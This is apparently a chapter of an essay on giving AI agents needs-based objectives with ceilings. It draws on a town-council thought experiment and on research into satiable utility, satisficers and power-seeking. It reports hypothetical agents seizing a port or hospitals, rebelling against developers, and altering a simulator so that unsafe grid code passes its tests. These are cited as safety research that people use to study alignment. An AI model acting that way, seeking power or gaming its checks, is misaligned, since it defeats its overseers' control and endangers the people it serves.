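When Smith's body became worse at absorbing the vitamin, most people still gave him enough fruit to gain as much as Jones. When he merely liked the fruit less, very few did, and 47 per cent chose the division with the highest total gain. But in the most extreme version of the needs question, equal gains would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit and Smith with the other 22 pieces of fruit. Support for equal gains then fell to 38 per cent, and 12 per cent favoured giving all the grapefruit to Jones.

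This is good evidence that people limit how much they will give up to help the person who is hardest to help. It is weaker evidence about whether needs come before wants. Both men wanted the vitamin for their health, and no amount was enough for either, so participants were weighing one man's need against another's.

Konow (2001), in *Fair and Square*, tested a theory of justice using telephone interviews and written questionnaires. According to Miller, the results show that people tend to favour outcomes that meet everyone's needs but will accept some unmet need for a large gain in efficiency, so they don't give needs lexical priority. In the housing experiment in *Needs as reference points* (Weiss, Bauer and Traub, 2017), people's ratings of justice kept rising after a household had enough space, though more slowly. This suggests that people still see some value in having more than enough,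 which is consistent with giving needs extra weight but not absolute priority.

People may answer differently when money is at stake. In *Basic Needs Satisfaction as a Fundamental Distributive Principle*, Dohmen, Meyer and Walkowitz (2026) ran five experiments with 446 people in Germany and Georgia. Each participant read how much a person needed to live on, then chose between ways of dividing income among herself and four others. The choices were hypothetical in two experiments and could affect real payments in the other three. The table shows one choice from the German version, in which the threshold was 630 and the participant was person 2. The last two columns are calculated from the payments.

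| Option | Payments to persons 1 to 5 | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,210, 1,720, 1,080, 530, 180 | 550 | 212,500 |
| B | 3,010, 1,620, 1,480, 430, 280 | 550 | 162,500 |
| C | 3,110, 1,620, 1,090, 720, 180 | 450 | 202,500 |

Option A is best for the participant, B for the poorest person, and C for reducing total shortfall. Across the experiments, about 31 per cent took the selfish option in this choice, and 28 per cent gave up some of their own income to reduce total shortfall. There were five such choices, and the share of participants who chose the option with the smallest total shortfall at least once is 34 per cent in the paper's introduction but 48.6 per cent in its results section. Only 4 per cent chose it every time.

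That last figure probably understates how many people put needs first. Another 15.7 per cent always chose the option that was best for the poorest person, which is also what an agent minimizing squared shortfall would do. So about one in five participants behaved as if needs had strict priority on one measure or the other. The rest chose on some other basis at least once, often their own income, which an agent working for the town wouldn't have to consider.

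One of the Georgian experiments used the actual monthly incomes of 113 people in Tbilisi. The payments added to what each person already had, so a choice could lift someone living below the subsistence level above it for that month. Only 2.7 per cent of these participants chose the option with the smallest total shortfall at least four times out of five, compared with 24.4 per cent of students in a Tbilisi laboratory. The two groups differed in age and background as well as in what was at stake, but the result gives little reason to think that people become stricter about needs when the needs are real.

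## Why a ceiling on the objective might make an agent safer

However the council weighs needs against wants, it also has to worry about how far its agent will go to serve either. Suppose the agent farms the town's land and can reliably produce the 1,000 sacks of rice the town needs each year. It could instead try to take over the region's port and granaries, with a 1 per cent chance of bringing in a million sacks. If the attempt fails, the council will switch the agent off and there will be no rice.

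If the agent values every sack equally and without limit, the attempt is worth 10,000 sacks in expectation and farming is worth 1,000, so a maximizer tries to seize the port. Better locks don't solve the problem, because for any chance of success above zero, some prize is large enough to outweigh farming. If the chance were one in a million, a prize of two billion sacks would be enough. The port is a way to get rice, so the agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

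With a ceiling of 1,000 sacks on the objective, the attempt is worth 1 per cent of 1,000, or 10, because the other 999,000 sacks add nothing. Farming is still worth 1,000, so the agent farms.

More generally, let M be the ceiling, v the value the agent can secure by ordinary means, and p the chance that a gamble succeeds. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, the gamble is worth at most pM, so the agent takes it only if

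p > v / M

No gamble can beat farming when it brings in the full 1,000 sacks, but if it brings in only 400, a gamble with a 41 per cent chance of success can. A ceiling protects the town best when the agent can get close to it by ordinary means, which is a reason to prefer a modest threshold to a very high one. An agent close to its ceiling may still want spare resources to make sure it stays there, but not because it hopes for an enormous gain.

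Diminishing returns provide some of the same protection without a ceiling. If the agent's utility is the natural logarithm of (1 + sacks), farming is worth about 6.9. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning would beat that only if the prize were around 10³⁰⁰ sacks, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But with a 50 per cent chance, a little over a million sacks would be enough. Logarithmic utility therefore makes the agent ignore remote chances in practice, but it will still gamble when it has a reasonable chance of winning.

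### What the objective leaves out

An agent can also do damage without taking any risk, by using up things its designer forgot to mention. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers to contract writers, since neither can fully put their intentions into terms that will guide someone else's behaviour.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People value several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the designer can put only some of them into the agent's objective. The objective is strictly increasing, meaning that more of any listed feature always counts as better. They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources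 to raise a listed feature, so it would not yet have settled.

This isn't always a disaster, because the lowest level of a feature might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss is unlimited. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective covers only two of these. Value to people rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two the designer picks.

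Suppose the town has 100 fields, some planted with rice and the rest wooded. The objective includes only rice. Residents want some of each, so let the land's true value to them be the square root of the number of rice fields plus the square root of the number of wooded fields.

| Rice fields | Woodland fields | Value to residents | Unlimited objective | Objective with a ceiling at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
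| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 30 |

The agent with the unlimited objective ploughs all 100 fields and leaves residents worse off than when it started with 10. The agent with a ceiling at 30 can leave 70 fields alone, which gives residents nearly as much value as possible. The proof doesn't apply to this agent because it gains nothing by cutting down one more field of trees.

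The difference between a satiable objective and one that is only bounded matters here. The bounded function from the earlier rice example, 1 − e^(−x), is strictly increasing, so the proof applies to it and the woodland disappears. A ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches is enough to discourage long shots, but to spare the woodland without any further change to the objective, the agent has to be able to reach the ceiling.

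### Why a satisfied agent might not stop

In the last column of the table, the agent scores 30 whether it ploughs 30 fields or all 100, so it has no reason either to cut down the woodland or to spare it. If it ploughs everything because that is the simplest plan to compute, it still gets a perfect score.

This changes if the agent loses a small amount, say 0.01, for every field it ploughs. With the ceiling, 30 fields now score 29.7 and 100 fields score 29, so the agent stops at 30. Any penalty between 0 and 1 per field has the same effect. The unlimited objective is much harder to fix this way, because no fixed penalty per field makes the agent stop partway. If the penalty is below 1, every field is still worth ploughing, and if it is above 1, none is.

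The penalty also has to cover the right things. An agent penalized only for ploughing could flood the woodland to make a reservoir. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent leaves unchanged every feature that the objective omits, improving a suitably chosen objective makes people better off. But they admit that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of features, and the designer omitted these features because nobody could list them all.

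Their other repair is to let people update the objective as they see what the agent does. If the agent may waste resources freely, the only way to guarantee that people don't end up worse off is to switch it off at once. If it takes resources from omitted features only to improve listed ones, people can gain by listing the features where a unit of resources currently matters most to them, then changing the list as conditions change. This works only if the agent doesn't interfere with the updates and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. A ceiling with a small penalty for acting should help people keep up, because an agent that pauses at 30 fields gives the council time to notice that the objective doesn't mention trees.

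In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more worrying conclusion about objectives that designers fix in advance and that depend only on outcomes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety level no higher than what an agent acting blindly would achieve. A robot with random settings in its control network just falls over, which is useless but fairly harmless, but a very capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could drastically change the world.

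They prove that, under certain assumptions, an objective needs at least

D / a

bits of information about what people value if a highly capable agent is to stay above the safety level. Here a is the greatest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Suppose D is 2 bits and a is one in a billion. The designer then has to supply at least two billion bits. The number is so large because the designer can't know which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify a great many of them.

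A threshold doesn't avoid this result. Every objective in the model already has a best outcome, and several outcomes can tie for it. When they do, the agent picks by a fixed ordering that doesn't depend on which outcome is better for people. "Everyone in town has ten sacks" is true of a pleasant town and of one where the agent has locked everyone indoors. One of the paper's examples makes the same point, although the paper doesn't present it as one about ceilings. A coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its objective rewards having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Outages can't fall below zero and the code can't do better than pass every test, so both aims can be fully met. But most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when readings get too high, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes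 fully satisfy its objective but make a huge blackout more likely.

The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This seems far too pessimistic for a town, where someone who dislikes losing 60 fields of woodland will probably dislike losing 61. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the required information could still be enormous if outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. That may be right for some systems, depending on how the outcomes divide into groups.

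They also find that a limited agent can do better than one acting blindly. In this part of the model, the agent chooses its behaviour P to maximize

λ × (expected value on the objective) − (distance of P from a default)

where the default is how a well-chosen but uninformed agent would behave, and λ is the strength of optimization. For some objectives and some λ above zero, people end up better off than under the default, however little information the objective contains.

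A ceiling strengthens this kind of limit. Staying at the default carries no penalty, so the agent will never move farther from it than λ times the most it could gain by leaving. If its objective can rise by at most 30, the distance can be at most 30λ. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain justifies any distance.

### An offer of $394

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies the argument about long shots to a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In their example, its goal is to make paperclips. If developers will shut it down as soon as they notice that it is misaligned, it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying such systems for their work, and training all systems to value extra money or computing power less the more they have.

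Let w be the system's wealth in dollars and let its utility be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Success might bring it the whole universe, but its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it cooperates, its developers promise to pay it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will keep the promise. Cooperating is therefore worth

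0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This exceeds 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196. Taking logarithms gives x > 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough, however large the prize for rebelling. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would have to be offered more than 98 per cent of the prize.

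If p is the chance of payment and q the chance that rebellion succeeds, the payment has to be more than

100 × ln( p / (p − q) )

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | $11 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 90% | 89% | $450 |
| 90% | 95% | No amount is enough |

The system still maximizes expected utility, which Forethought stresses is compatible with this kind of risk aversion. It has a reason to turn down a gamble, but its utility is bounded rather than satiable, so it would still take any resources it could get at no risk, including woodland.

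The last row of the table shows the most serious limit. If a system is nearly certain that it would win a rebellion, being paid can't be a surer option, so it rebels. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and look instead to earlier, weaker systems, which might suspect that any chance to rebel is a test. They think developers could pay these systems to reveal their real goals and to help make later systems safe. This seems reasonable if developers keep their promises and have enough time between the earlier systems and the later ones.

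Developers also have to produce a system with roughly this utility function. They can train it on small gambles, but they can't safely test it by offering it a real chance to take over the world. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training can make fairly small language models risk-averse in unfamiliar settings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that four leading models become more cautious as stakes rise to $10 million, but those stakes are far smaller than control of the world.

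Developers have a good deal of room for error in setting the strength of the risk aversion. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very capable system. If the number were much larger than 0.01, the system still wouldn't try to take over the world, but it would steal small amounts. At 0.1, for example, it would value a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 at about 0.63, and a 51 per cent chance of being paid $394 at only 0.51.

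### Limits on the agent's gains and on people's gains

Forethought's ceiling applies to what the system gets for itself, while the town's applies to what residents get. Thornley and MacAskill compare their proposal to how investment firms pay traders. Most traders are cautious with their own money, but their bonuses can make them take more risk with the firm's. In the same way, an agent might have little use for a second thousand dollars, but the council could still pay it to keep improving residents' lives without limit. A ceiling on what residents receive would require the agent to stop helping at some point, even if the agent posed no danger.

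The two ceilings coincide if the agent cares only about people's welfare, and Forethought warns against giving such an agent the utility function above, which has a ceiling but no floor. Let w now measure human welfare, with zero as its present level. The best possible future adds at most 1 to the agent's utility, while a fall to −2,000 subtracts about 485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of that fall lowers the agent's expected utility by almost 5, so it would refuse any plan with that risk, however much good the plan would almost certainly do. Thornley and MacAskill suggest it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of something worse.

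An objective built from shortfalls can have a floor as well as a ceiling. If four residents each need ten sacks of rice, their total shortfall lies between 0 and 40 sacks, because nobody can have less than no rice. The objective has a floor as long as the group of people is fixed and the designer measures their needs on a scale with a lowest point. If the agent has to count everyone who might ever live, the possible shortfall has no limit and the objective has no floor.

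Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Alex Mallen wrote in March 2026, also concerns what the system gets for itself. Forethought would train a system to have a ceiling, whereas Mallen suggests that some unintended preferences may already have one that is easy to reach. For example, training might leave a system wanting high scores from whoever grades its work. Developers could give it high scores as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Mallen compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

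Suppose developers give the system 99 per cent of what it could hope to gain by rebelling, and it is 90 per cent sure that they will keep doing so. If it has no other unintended preferences, it should cooperate unless it thinks a rebellion has more than about an 89 per cent chance of success (0.99 × 0.9). As in Forethought's calculation, it may rebel if it is very confident of winning or doesn't trust its developers.

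Another weakness of Mallen's proposal is that satisfying one preference can make another more important. If easily satisfied preferences account for 90 per cent of a system's unintended motivation and a desire for power accounts for the other 10 per cent, then satisfying the first group leaves the desire for power as the main unintended motivation. The system would still have something to lose if developers caught it, which should make it more careful than a system that wanted only power. Mallen points out that feeding people who oppose a government can likewise give them more time to organize against it. Developers would therefore need to be fairly confident that the system has no ambitious goal alongside its easily satisfied preferences. They would also need to find out what those preferences are. When Mallen offered Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards, it largely denied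 having preferences of this kind.

### How much of the safety comes from needs

A wish for high scores is a preference with a ceiling. It is a need, in the sense used here, only if going without high scores would seriously harm the system. An objective can concern needs or preferences, and either kind can have a ceiling or not, so a designer has four combinations to choose from.

| | With a ceiling | Without a ceiling |
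|---|---|---|
| **Needs** | Bring each of the town's present residents up to ten sacks | Prevent as many deaths as possible, for ever |
| **Preferences** | Build the one bandstand that residents asked for | Satisfy as many wishes as possible |

Preventing deaths serves the most vital need, but the agent can never finish, because there will be another death to prevent for as long as there are people. Suppose it can either save 1,000 lives for certain by running the town's clinic, or take a 1 per cent chance of seizing every hospital in the region and saving a million lives over the coming centuries. The attempt saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so the agent makes it, by the same reasoning the rice maximizer applied to the port. The agent that has to build a bandstand has no use for the port or the hospitals once it has the wood and some carpenters. Whether an agent takes such long shots therefore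 depends directly on whether its objective has a ceiling, and at most indirectly on what the objective is.

The objective's content matters more for what the objective leaves out, and needs don't always have the advantage there. Residents who love the woodland would say so if the agent asked what they wanted, whereas a list of needs might not mention it. An agent that knew their preferences exactly would plough 50 fields and stop, even without a ceiling. But a list based on Doyal and Gough's theory includes autonomy even if nobody thinks to ask for it.

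Needs also help a designer decide where to put the ceiling. Preferences alone don't determine whether it should be ten sacks each or the $10 million that many people chose in Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery. The choice affects safety because an agent gambles when its chance of success exceeds the fraction of the ceiling it can already secure. If ordinary work can provide only 1 per cent of $10 million each, the agent will gamble on a 2 per cent chance of seizing the rest. If the ceiling is ten sacks each and ordinary work can provide that, the agent has nothing to gain by gambling.

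That advantage depends on which need the agent serves. A reasonably prosperous town can meet the thresholds for food and shelter. But suppose the objective counts every treatable illness as an unmet need, and the town can afford to treat only 60 per cent of cases. The agent is then well short of its ceiling and might take a gamble with a 61 per cent chance of paying for the rest.

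## How unlimited demands return under a ceiling

When every resident has ten sacks of rice, an agent whose objective stops rising at ten sacks each has nothing left to gain only if nobody will be hungry again next winter, ten sacks will go on counting as enough, and the agent is certain that everyone has ten sacks. In a real town, all three conditions will probably fail.

### Paying for certainty

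Suppose the town's stores are full, but there is a 1 per cent chance that damp, theft or a miscount will leave somebody short. The agent aims to maximize the probability that everyone's needs are met. Each million pounds it spends on better granaries, guards and stocktaking removes nine tenths of the remaining risk.

| Spending | Remaining risk | Gain from the last million, in percentage points |
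|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1% | – |
| £1 million | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| £2 million | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| £3 million | 0.001% | 0.009 |
| £4 million | 0.0001% | 0.0009 |

The gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so an agent with no other use for the money will spend all of it and look for more. The objective "everyone has ten sacks" is satiable because it can be fully met, but the probability of meeting it only approaches 1, as 1 − e^(−x) does. Uncertainty therefore turns a satiable objective into one that is only bounded. The agent will still refuse wild gambles, but it will cut down the woodland to build granaries if that makes a shortfall even slightly less likely.

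In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem with an agent that must make exactly one million paperclips. As *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* recounts, the agent can never rule out that it "merely hallucinated making the million paperclips", so it always expects to gain a little by checking again. People don't behave like this, partly because checking one thing takes time from their other aims. But giving the agent more aims of the same kind may not help. If it wants a designer suit, a handbag and a watch, it can keep testing all three for signs of forgery. Similarly, an agent that has apparently met all eleven of Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs can keep checking all eleven.

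The danger this creates depends on how the agent could reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is down to 0.01 per cent, and the agent considers seizing the region's port to reduce it further. If a failed attempt would get the agent switched off and leave the town without rice, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 99.99 per cent. So an agent close to its ceiling has very little reason to start a fight it might lose. It has much more reason to do things that nobody will resist, such as quietly buying up all the timber in the valley. The deterrent against taking the port also disappears if the agent becomes powerful enough to be almost sure of succeeding.

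The small penalty that saved the woodland in the previous section also works here. If the penalty subtracts 0.01 percentage points from the agent's score for every million pounds spent, the agent stops after the second million, because the third would gain only 0.009. But the agent also won't spend a million pounds to remove a chance of less than one in 10,000 that somebody goes short. That seems sensible to me from a taxpayer's point of view, but a council that puts needs strictly before everything else can't agree to it.

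### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

The council could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of meeting everyone's needs. This makes the agent a satisficer. Once the first plan passes, it has no reason either to build a better granary or to avoid building one.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that such an agent may be as dangerous as a maximizer. Let U be the utility on which the agent satisfices and E the expected value. Then in general

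E(U, if there is an agent maximizing U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing on U)

because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, then turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the maximizer to carry out the plan will reach the level too. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this could well be easier than working through a complicated plan.

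The inequality shows only that the satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, not that it would want to. If it already has a plan that meets its threshold, it is just as content with that plan. But a commenter called BruceyB found a case in which the satisficer has a reason to change. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is too few. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

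Another commenter replied that Sally needn't rewrite anything if she can choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it. She just decides to refuse the nine. In this game she then acts as a maximizer would, but in games where several strategies reach her level, she can still pick any of them.

Other commenters objected that the limit belongs inside the utility function. It makes a large difference where the designer puts it. Compare

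min(E[x], 9) and E[min(x, 9)]

for a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble gets full marks on the formula on the left. On the other formula it is worth 0.000009. Armstrong answered that an agent of the second kind is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and the two sides agreed that they were mostly arguing about the word "satisficer".

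For an objective built from needs, though, the difference is substantive. The town's ceiling is inside the expectation, as in the formula on the right. If the town's satisficer turned itself into a maximizer of the same objective, it would become the agent that keeps buying granaries, not the one that gambles everything on a million sacks. Armstrong's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for the repair than for the ceiling.

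Some obvious ways to strengthen the repair have problems of their own. If the agent must also keep its estimate from ever falling below 99 per cent, it can stop inspecting the stores, because without new information it never has to lower the estimate. An agent forbidden to become a maximizer can still build one as a helper, and the helper might keep working after the satisficer has met its goal. Both Armstrong's critics and his supporters thought it would be hard to write a rule against every version of this.

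*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complete design. The user specifies a set of acceptable average results, and the agent has to achieve an average within that set. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each. Before every action, the agent works out which averages it can still reach and passes a suitable target on to the next step. If Sally worked this way with a target of 8.75, losing would give her eight, so winning would have to give her 9.5 on average. If she won, she would toss a second coin to decide between nine and ten. Because she keeps track of the target from one step to the next, she has no need to rewrite herself.

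Many policies usually satisfy the target, so Dima and colleagues add safety criteria that favour cautious actions. They prove that the agent meets any target that is feasible in its model of the world, as long as the model is finite and never returns to an earlier state. But the target applies to the average, so a 10 per cent chance of 100 sacks, and otherwise none, also meets a target of ten. To rule this out, the council would have to state the target in terms of min(x, 10), where x is the number of sacks, because the gamble then averages only one.

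In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a forum discussion from February 2026, one participant observes that current AI models satisfice and don't seem to reason about reducing the last bit of uncertainty. Another replies that they stop mainly because they handle long tasks badly, and that more capable models with the same values would maximize. Neither offers experimental evidence. The observation is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, but nobody built those to maximize an explicit probability, so the council can learn little from it about an agent built to do so.

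### Power-seeking without maximizing

Armstrong's satisficer becomes dangerous by changing into something else. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a satisficer can tend to seek power without changing. By power they mean, roughly, the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Their satisficer picks with equal probability among all options whose expected utility reaches a set level.

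The paper illustrates the result with a version of the video game Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost eats Pac-Man, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. He has to stay alive to get either fruit. The paper assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in each of the six possible orders, and counts how many of these orders make the agent more likely to survive than to die.

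| Agent | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 orders | 0 orders | 2 orders |
| Satisficer with a level of 3 | 2 orders | 4 orders | 0 orders |

The satisficer is certain to survive in the two orders that give death a utility of 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach the level, so it chooses between them at random. Satisficing makes the agent indifferent more often, but no order makes it more likely to die than to live.

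The general theorem applies when the options that require power contain n copies of the options that don't. For any set of utilities, at least n times as many orders then favour the larger group as favour the smaller one. This holds for satisficers, for agents that minimize utility, and for any other agent that chooses only by its options' expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli say this doesn't prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. They also don't regard the tendency as worrying in a system whose aims match people's interests.

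In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting. He discusses an earlier theorem about optimal agents, on which the satisficer result builds. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more possible rankings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

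He also imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can't return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most orders favour going there. Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad options. They can accept the result, which would mean there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or they can say that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which would mean the number of states was never a good guide.

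This is a good reply for an agent that really has the council's objective. The council doesn't choose utilities at random, and nobody would ask for most rearrangements of "everyone has ten sacks". The theorem is more relevant if training might give an agent a goal that nobody chose, though even then it doesn't establish how likely each goal is.

But the satisficer's random choice causes trouble even when its goal is exactly right. Suppose the agent has worked out 1,000 plans that each have at least a 99 per cent chance of feeding everyone. Twenty use only the town's own land, and the other 980 begin by taking over the port, because controlling it opens up many ways to feed the town. If the agent picks a plan at random, it has a 98 per cent chance of taking over the port. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. A driver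 who turns the wheel at random ends up in a ditch, but one who picks a random destination may go a long way. A satisficer choosing among finished plans is like the driver who picks a random destination.

A satisficer therefore needs a good rule for choosing among plans that pass. The council could tell it to pick the one that uses the least land. That would exclude the port, but the rule is itself a small maximization problem, and an agent that minimizes land might poison the river with fertilizer. A set of cautious criteria like those of Dima and colleagues seems safer than optimizing a single quantity, though somebody still has to choose the criteria.

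### When a tiny risk outranks every want

Giving needs strict priority over wants creates its own demand for certainty. Wants start to count only once the shortfall in needs reaches zero, and when outcomes are uncertain, the expected shortfall never quite reaches zero. Suppose the lorry that delivers timber for the bandstand adds a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody ends up a sack short. The expected shortfall rises by a billionth of a sack, so the agent refuses to build the bandstand, no matter how many people would enjoy it or for how long.

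Refusing doesn't make the agent's decisions sensible either, because leaving the bandstand unbuilt also carries tiny risks. Bored teenagers might break into the granary, for example. The agent ends up choosing between plans based on differences in risk that nobody can estimate, regardless of what residents want.

An obvious repair is to ignore small risks. Let the council set a cutoff at one in 10,000, so that a project may go ahead if its risk of leaving someone in need is lower than that. Now suppose residents want 1,000 projects, each of which endangers a different resident with a probability of one in 20,000. Every project passes. But the chance that at least one resident comes to serious harm is

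1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 4.9%

which is about 490 times the cutoff. The rule approves each project and forbids the package, although the package contains nothing except the projects. An agent that wanted to build a dangerous road could get it approved in a thousand short stretches.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), against theories that forbid ever intentionally killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them, or he may be innocent. Suppose the theory permits shooting when the chance that he is innocent is low enough, and add a second skier on another slope. The chance that each skier is innocent may then be below the cutoff, while the chance that shooting both kills at least one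 innocent person is above it. Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) raises the same problem for lexical priority in general, which includes giving needs priority over wants.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints of this kind protect people one at a time. They argued that we shouldn't add up risks to different people, because no single person faces the total. Their view fits the 1,000 projects quite well, since each resident's own risk is one in 20,000. It wouldn't permit 1,000 projects that all endanger the same resident, whose risk would be 4.9 per cent. The reply becomes harder to accept as the numbers grow. A million projects that each endanger a different person would seriously harm about 50 people, and we could predict this before starting.

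Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018) that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance if they borrow more from decision theory than critics have assumed. They could naturally borrow the idea of choosing a whole plan, as Sally did when she decided her strategy before the toss. The council would then apply its cutoff to everything the agent intends to do, and splitting the road into stretches would no longer help.

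This removes the inconsistency, but the agent then has a fixed budget of risk. If 1,000 projects have to share a total risk of one in 10,000, each can have a risk of about one in ten million, a thousandth of what the cutoff allowed when it applied to each project separately. The council also has to decide how long a plan lasts, because if the same budget has to cover a century instead of one year, each year is allowed only a hundredth as much risk. Once the agent has used up the budget, it must refuse every remaining want that carries any risk, including the last bandstand on the list, just as it would without a cutoff.

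Giving needs a large but finite weight avoids all of this. Suppose serious harm to one resident counts as a loss of a million points. A one in 20,000 risk of that harm then counts as an expected loss of 50 points. If a project with this risk brings residents 60 points of enjoyment, the agent approves it. The agent also approves the package of 1,000, because 60,000 points of enjoyment exceed the expected loss of 50,000. It always gives the same answer for the single project and the package. The drawback is that enough small pleasures can outweigh a serious harm, which strict priority was supposed to prevent. I find it hard to see how a council could run a town without accepting this for small risks, since every road it builds will probably hurt somebody eventually.

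### Every winter and every newcomer

People who have eaten today need to eat again tomorrow. Four residents who need ten sacks each use 40 sacks a winter. Providing for "everyone, always" means supplying 40 sacks every winter without end, plus ten more a winter for each person who is born or moves in, so the total is unlimited even though each winter's need is finite.

A long horizon also makes certainty more valuable. If the chance that somebody goes short is the same each year, and the years are independent, the chance that nobody ever does falls as follows.

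| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Cutting the annual risk of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of avoiding failure by 0.9 percentage points for an agent that plans one year ahead, and by about 54 for an agent that plans for a century. Over all time, any constant risk makes failure certain, so an agent with no limit on its planning has to keep reducing the risk to have any chance of never failing. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, for example, that chance is about 98 per cent. But continuing to halve the risk for ever would probably take more and more resources.

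The council could avoid this all-or-nothing objective by having the agent add up the winters in which each person has enough. But that total has no ceiling, so a small chance of feeding people for a million years outweighs feeding them this winter, as with the long shots in the previous section.

The agent may also have a reason to influence how many people are born. If it earns a point for each person who has enough, it can always gain by encouraging another birth. If it instead loses points for shortfalls, each new person lowers its expected score. A child with a 1 per cent chance of ending up one sack short adds 0.01 sacks to the expected shortfall, so the agent does better if nobody has children.

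Designers can make the task finite by limiting whose needs count, for how long, or where.

| Limit | Rice the agent must provide | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The four present residents, for up to 60 more winters | At most 2,400 sacks | Children born later and people who move in |
| Present residents, for ten winters | 400 sacks | Hunger in the eleventh winter |
| Whoever lives in the town, with no end date | 40 sacks a winter at first, with no final total | Everyone outside the town |

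Limiting the objective to a list of people alive now removes the agent's interest in births, but if Ana has a daughter next year, the agent has no reason of its own to feed her. A geographical limit covers the daughter but not people in the next village. It also lets the agent reduce the shortfall by persuading hungry people to leave, and without an end date the total still isn't finite.

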